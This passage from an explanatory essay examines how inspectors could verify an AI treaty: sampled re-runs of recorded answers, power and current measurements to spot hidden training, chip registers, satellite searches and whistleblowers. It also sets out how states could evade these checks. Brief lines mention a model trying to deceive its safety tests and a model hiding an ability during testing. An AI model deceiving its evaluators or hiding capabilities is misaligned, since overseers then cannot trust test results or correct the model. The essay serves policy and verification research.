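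If three quarters of the packets were filler, inspectors would need about 12,800 challenges to reach 3,200 real records. The results would have to leave out which challenges had landed on filler, because the proportion of filler would reveal how busy the data centre was.

If American inspectors challenge a particular chip in Guizhou, China may suspect that somebody there has leaked information. The inspectors could hide that request among 19 random ones, but this would take twenty times the work. China may also insist on a public random draw for every challenge, to prevent the Americans from using challenges to gather secrets, and this would rule out chosen challenges. A treaty could allow a small quota of chosen challenges. Alternatively, China could load all 40 models into the trusted cluster and let inspectors choose there without China seeing the choice. At 200 gigabytes each, the models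 would fill only 8 terabytes, whereas recorded traffic is much too large to load this way.

Challenge results also reveal information cumulatively. At 3,200 pass-or-fail results a day, inspectors could in theory extract 146 kilobytes a year, or roughly 25,000 words. Reporting a single result for each day's batch would reduce this to 46 bytes a year, but inspectors would not know which record had failed. The system for questioning hidden code described in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) limits the number of questions so that a malicious inspector can extract only about 80 bits per session. That is far too little to copy a model but enough to reveal a location, since specifying any point on Earth to the nearest metre takes about 49 bits.

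States would find it hardest to keep secrets when a check fails. Scher and Thiergart consider software that flags forbidden requests to a model, and warn that confirming a flagged request may be difficult without exposing sensitive information. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous results in stages, first asking for clarification, then conducting a focused investigation or a more intrusive check of limited scope. An honest state would then reveal little in normal times, but every false alarm could expose one of its secrets. Inspectors would also have a reason to design tests that raise false alarms.

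### Classified models

Suppose the United States has 40 models and five are classified, including one that analyses intercepted messages. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for such work and that a treaty may have to cover it. The United States could leave the five models out of its inventory, commit to them without revealing the contents of their entries, or allow tests on them inside a trusted cluster.

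| Treatment | What China could conclude | What China could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the treaty | Which sites are exempt, and perhaps how large they are | Any violation at those sites |
| Committed but never opened | The United States cannot rewrite those entries later | A listed model breaks the rules |
| Tested in a trusted cluster | Certain committed models passed or failed | A model hid its ability, or the site runs a different one |

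The nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for leaving military sites out. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that imperfect monitoring can still be enough for a deal, and that Iran might have found more intrusive monitoring too dangerous.

An exemption for AI could have a much larger effect, since 100,000 exempt H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in less than four months. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that governments could continue an AI race in secret if inspectors checked only some data centres. A cap on exempt chips would help, since the same run would take ten years with 3,170 H100s. However, the armed forces might need more chips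 than that for permitted work. Inspectors could check the cap by counting chips, without learning what the chips did.

Committing to the five models would expose very little. If their entries looked like all the others, China would not know how many were classified. The United States could also prove in zero knowledge that a military data centre was running a listed model. China could then conclude that the United States had fixed the model by a certain date, but not that the model was legal.

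The commitment might become more useful later. After an accident, the United States could open one entry to show which model had been involved. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a state warning that one of its models has tried to deceive its safety tests. Other governments might dismiss the warning as a trick to slow them down unless the state had records to support it.

Tests would give China more information but also carry more risk. Harack raises doubts about confidential computing, so the test would need a heavily guarded neutral site. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the checking hardware inside a military data centre with no outside connection. Only a short statement of compliance would leave the centre. In either case, a failed test could reveal a secret. If the treaty limited skill at cyberattacks, China would learn from a failed test that the United States had a model with that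 skill.

The United States would therefore prefer to submit only models it expected to pass. To prevent this, it would have to commit to all five before a random draw decided which one to test. For a first agreement, unopened commitments and a cap on exempt chips seem more realistic, since they would create a record without putting any classified model in a shared building.

These options suit models in data centres better than models in weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of serious work.

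### Spying and concentrated power

A neutral inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that states would have to trust the inspector to report violations fairly and to keep spies out, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

Baker and colleagues warn that network taps and sensors might also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose open designs and random teardowns, like those proposed for chips, and would have the inspected state limit what the devices could send. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it hard for an inspector to send a sabotage command to thousands of them at once.

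Even honest inspections could give governments too much power over companies and citizens. Baker and colleagues' framework covers only large-scale activity, partly as a safeguard against this, and so would leave most researchers and small firms alone. Aarne and Petrie want agreements to cover only genuine threats to international security, with protections in national law, and would keep the enforcement hardware out of personal devices. They also note that if the hardware only reports, the user always knows what the report contains and can refuse to provide it. The option to refuse protects users less under a treaty that treats refusal as a sign of guilt.

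Hardware that can block a computation needs stronger safeguards. Aarne and Petrie would require several states to approve any change to the rules. If chips needed a licence to run, one from any of several major states would be enough, so no single government could shut down a rival's data centres. Small clusters with slow connections could run anything, and states could permanently guarantee the right to use models that had passed their safety checks. That guarantee would be a problem if a later test showed that one of those models was dangerous.

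The worst abuse Aarne and Petrie describe would begin with a secret flaw in the hardware. A state that found one could free its own chips from the rules, then veto any change that would free everyone else's. They think this possibility alone might make hardware enforcement unacceptable to major powers. They expect agreements based only on reporting to be more stable in most cases, because a state that caught its rival cheating could stop complying at once.

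## What the schemes can show about undeclared models

Suppose American inspectors re-run 3,200 answers from a data centre in Guizhou every day for a year, and all of them match models on China's list. They could conclude that nearly all the recorded answers came from listed models, but they would learn nothing about work the gateway did not record or about data centres they did not know about.

Comparing hashes, re-running answers and checking proofs all start from a record of some computation, so none of them can show that the record is complete. To conclude that China runs no undeclared model at scale, verifiers would also have to know about every large group of chips and account for everything those chips did.

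### How much a clean inspection is worth

A state with a secret model will run it wherever inspectors are least likely to find it. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching an unlisted model among recorded answers, a 60% chance of catching one that runs in a declared chip's idle time, and a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheating state would build the hidden data centre.

If the inspectors first thought there was a 10% chance that the state was cheating, and a cheating state had an 80% chance of getting through the year undetected, a year without findings should lower their estimate only to about 8%, because 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08. If every check had at least a 60% chance of detecting cheating, the estimate would fall to about 4% or less.

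Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed in one number, how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three, the United States wanted at least seven, and they never agreed. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

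### Accounting for the energy that chips use

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the work the chips did. Electricity is a natural thing to measure, because every operation uses some and inspectors can attach their own meter to the power cable. The total has three parts:

energy used = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

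The meter shows only the total. Inspectors could calculate the hidden operations if they knew everything else, but the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the most efficient 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the least efficient 32-bit ones. The number format made the biggest difference, but the values being multiplied also mattered. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy because it switches fewer transistors.

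A state could use this variation to hide work. Suppose it declares 16-bit work that takes up 42% of a chip's capacity. Even if inspectors can confirm the format, they have to accept anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation as honest. The state arranges its declared work to use 1.10 and puts the saved energy into hidden 8-bit operations, which use 0.51 each. That is enough energy for hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the overhead allows another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The hidden work would fit in the remaining 58% of the chip's time because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

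In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out hidden work exceeding what the whole chip could do in the declared format. In practice, a state might not be able to achieve all these savings at once. When Kimpson and colleagues built a disguised run, they hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors can do much better if they know more about the work. Each row of this table assumes everything in the rows above it:

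| What inspectors know or assume | Most work a state could hide, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work uses, from re-running it | 34% |
| The hidden work is a realistic language-model calculation | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The second row also requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which they cannot yet read reliably. Without it, the limit stays at about 100%. The third row relies on measurements of two versions of one layer from a fairly small language model.

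If the same 5.9% share applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could amount to 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year. That is 190 times the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set for a training run.

The limit on hidden undeclared work drops to zero if declared work fills a chip completely. A treaty could therefore require states to run declared filler work when chips would otherwise be idle, but this would waste electricity, and few real jobs reach a chip's full speed. A training job running at 40% of full speed is near the level, 42%, at which a state could hide the most undeclared work.

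Inspectors could also use a re-run to calculate how much data the declared work should send, then compare this with the amount measured by a tap on the network cables. Unexplained traffic would suggest a hidden training run. A secret model that fits inside one server would send almost nothing between servers, so this method is much better at exposing large jobs.

Inspectors can also ask whether a declared use is plausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company claiming it used $1 billion worth of computation on weather simulations.

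### Recognising hidden training

Power measurements may be more useful for recognising what kind of work a data centre is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. A chatbot's power use also varies, but irregularly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

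They also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of runs that used this disguise. When they applied the disguise to a small language model, training took 93% more computation to reach the same performance.

These results come from simulated power readings. In a real building, a state might flatten the load by installing batteries that charge and discharge in time with the training. Inspectors would then have to put their meter between the batteries and the chips. Some permitted work also has a regular rhythm, so an alarm would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

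Measurements on individual chips are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models in training and in use, along with 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current readings, their software distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power while the chip updated the weights.

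Three of the four disguises tested failed at least 99% of the time against software trained on the other disguises. The software caught the fourth, which mixed short bursts of adapter training with ordinary use, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Chips also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these sensors to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine types of Nvidia chip. The method needs no extra equipment, but the state's own software reads the sensors and could report false values. The method also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. If inspectors checked 100,000 chips once each and none was training a model, they would get about 3,000 false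 alarms.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

The methods above are meant to detect signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the current a chip draws during each kind of declared work, then look for current that does not resemble the recordings.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 running a language model with 168 million weights. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. The software examined five-second stretches of current and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches looked unfamiliar.

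The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training bursts of 5 seconds to 4 minutes among periods when the model was serving users. It detected all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

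This is a very good result for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is also uncertain. The chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours, and although it produced no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Inspectors would need a second check that uses little compute, such as re-running the work recorded around the time of each alarm.

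A state could also sabotage the recordings. The software sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate recording of declared work exceeds it. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 in that recording, the threshold rose so much that the software completely missed one of the hidden runs. It raised no alarms on declared work either, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

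Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, just as they would have to check that a warhead used as a template was genuine. They would also need to test the software regularly on known training that resembles what a state might hide. The recordings would have to cover more than one day, because software that learned from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

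None of these studies tested whether a chip draws a different current when serving an unlisted model than when serving a listed one. If the two models had the same architecture, the difference would probably be tiny. Physical measurements therefore look most promising for finding secret training, while re-running recorded answers remains the better way to find a secret model in use.

### Tracking chips from the factory

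None of these measurements can help with a chip that inspectors do not know about. The main remedy is a register of chips and their owners, which inspectors also need to sample chips at random. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier and having producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes also recording what each chip is for. Customs officers would compare shipments with the register, and auditors would visit the data centres.

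Inspectors could use such a register much as the IAEA uses its accounts of nuclear material. Suppose factories have made a million chips, and inspectors have counted 940,000 in data centres and seen 40,000 destroyed. The other 20,000 might be lost, smuggled abroad or running in a hidden data centre. If they were H100s, they could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 19 months.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They argue that governments could halt production as a last resort.

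The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that finds data centres through news reports, satellite images, building permits and company documents. Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large facilities, so a government that also searched for smaller ones could find more.

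More of the chips have a known owner than a known location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A state with a million H100s could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 12 days.

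Locating a data centre may not reveal who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI explaining that AI companies rent chips from other companies, sometimes under secret arrangements. A treaty register would therefore need to list tenants as well as owners.

### Finding a hidden data centre

The cooling equipment is what most distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this clue fades as a facility shrinks:

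| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of this size | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a 12-metre container | About 116 days |

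They conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may fail below that. Their evidence includes an image-recognition program by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the last column shows that a data centre in a shipping container could reach the draft's limit on training in less than four months, so missing small sites could be a serious problem for a strict treaty.

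Electricity records could help, since a data centre uses a lot of power day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so a steady load of 10 megawatts is only a reason to look more closely. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of business customers with similar loads. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments might be more willing to share them with international inspectors.

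These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a state is hiding one, inspectors could not rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Such a facility would not have to draw power from the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

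A state could also put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably detect such a data centre only in very shallow or calm water, but observers might notice the maintenance. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, but the state would have to disguise the digging. No single method would reliably find either kind of site, so the paper recommends combining several.

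Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also check known data centres for hidden rooms, which would be easiest during construction.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a secret project may reveal what satellites cannot detect. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden AI research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

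Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets them inspect any site at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but no state has ever requested such an inspection. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and try to recruit insiders. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible and available in less than a year.

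The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each of 500 people independently had a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. With 50 people, it would fall to about 10%. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer people. Scher points out that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers.

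A lack of tips is weak evidence that a country has no undeclared models, especially if whistleblowers there risk prison. But a single good tip can lead inspectors to a site where finding one undeclared model in use would prove a violation.

### Copies and small-scale training

Inspectors could find every large data centre and still miss some undeclared models. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state could run a copy of a model with a terabyte of weights on 16 H100s without registering the chips. At the 2,000 tokens a second per chip assumed in the storage example, the copy could produce nearly 3 billion tokens a day. That might be plenty for designing a weapon or attacking computer networks, though it would not serve a large population.

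Lowering the threshold for registration would help only if inspectors could find the smaller clusters. Scher describes clusters of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. He also cites an estimate that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

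Fine-tuning a model on weapons data might need only one H100 for half a day. A re-run might expose the fine-tuned model if the state used it in a declared data centre, but inspectors would probably never learn of it if the state kept it on a private server.

A state could also divide a larger training run among small sites. Two clusters of 16 H100s, neither of which would need to register, could together perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year at full speed. Slow connections used to make training across separate sites difficult, but Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at it.

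For models this small, a treaty would have to rely mainly on national laws and on keeping dangerous weights from leaking. Limits on large-scale use would still restrict how many people or AI agents a secret copy could serve, but they would not help against a model that is dangerous even when it runs on a single server.

### Models from before the treaty

A stored model uses no chips, so meters and satellites could not detect one that a state had kept from before the treaty.

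To look for gaps in the historical record, inspectors could ask a company for its old training logs, electricity bills and chip purchase records, and compare the work its chips could have done with the models it declares. For example, 100,000 H100s running at full speed could have performed 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in the year before the treaty. If the records showed only that the chips had run at between 30% and 50% of full speed, 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would remain uncertain, enough for hundreds of training runs at the draft's limit.

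A company could also have altered its old records, since nobody had made it commit to them at the time. If companies started publishing monthly commitments now, that would stop them from inventing a new history once negotiations began, though it would not prove that a list was complete.

If somebody ran an old model, inspectors would have the same chance of catching it as any other unlisted model.

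### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Finding a secret project is useful only if other states still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making their AI more capable, but their supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, it can use all the chips it acquired during the pause.

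In Gan's example, a country that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to reach the other country's frozen level. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring each country would be willing to pay for. To deter cheating at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months. After two years, they would need the same chance within 5.7 months, which takes about twice as much monitoring. In the example, the required monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months.

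Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and the model leaves out the military secrets that monitoring might reveal. It also counts cheating as deterred when detection makes it unprofitable on average, so a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching cheating would need about six times as much monitoring from the start, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

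The time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited the production of new chips could slow the decline. Without that limit, states would have to improve their monitoring every year to keep the same protection.

### Claims about undeclared models

The evidence available in December 2026 supports narrow claims better than broad ones:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can inspectors get it now? |
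|---|---|---|
| This exact model is not on the list | The model's hash and a proof that the list does not contain it | Yes, if the treaty requires a suitable list, but changing one weight defeats the check |
| No unlisted model produced a significant share of the recorded answers | Complete traffic records and random re-runs | Not yet at full scale, though researchers have tested re-runs and designed the recording equipment |
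| No declared data centre is secretly training a large model | Trusted power or current meters, with re-runs to investigate alarms | Not yet, though tests on single chips and simulations are promising |
| Declared chips did no undeclared work | Records of all declared work, its energy use and the chips' clock speeds | No |
| No hidden data centre has 100,000 or more H100s | A chip register, satellite images, electricity data and human sources | Partly, since such a site would be hard to hide but not impossible |
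| No hidden data centre has 1,000 H100s | A nearly complete register of all existing chips | No, though tracking new chips from the factory would help over time |
| Nobody is running or fine-tuning a secret copy on a few machines | A search of every capable computer | No |
| No undeclared model from before the treaty is in storage | A full history of training and a search of every storage device | No |
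| The state has no undeclared models at all | All of the above | No |
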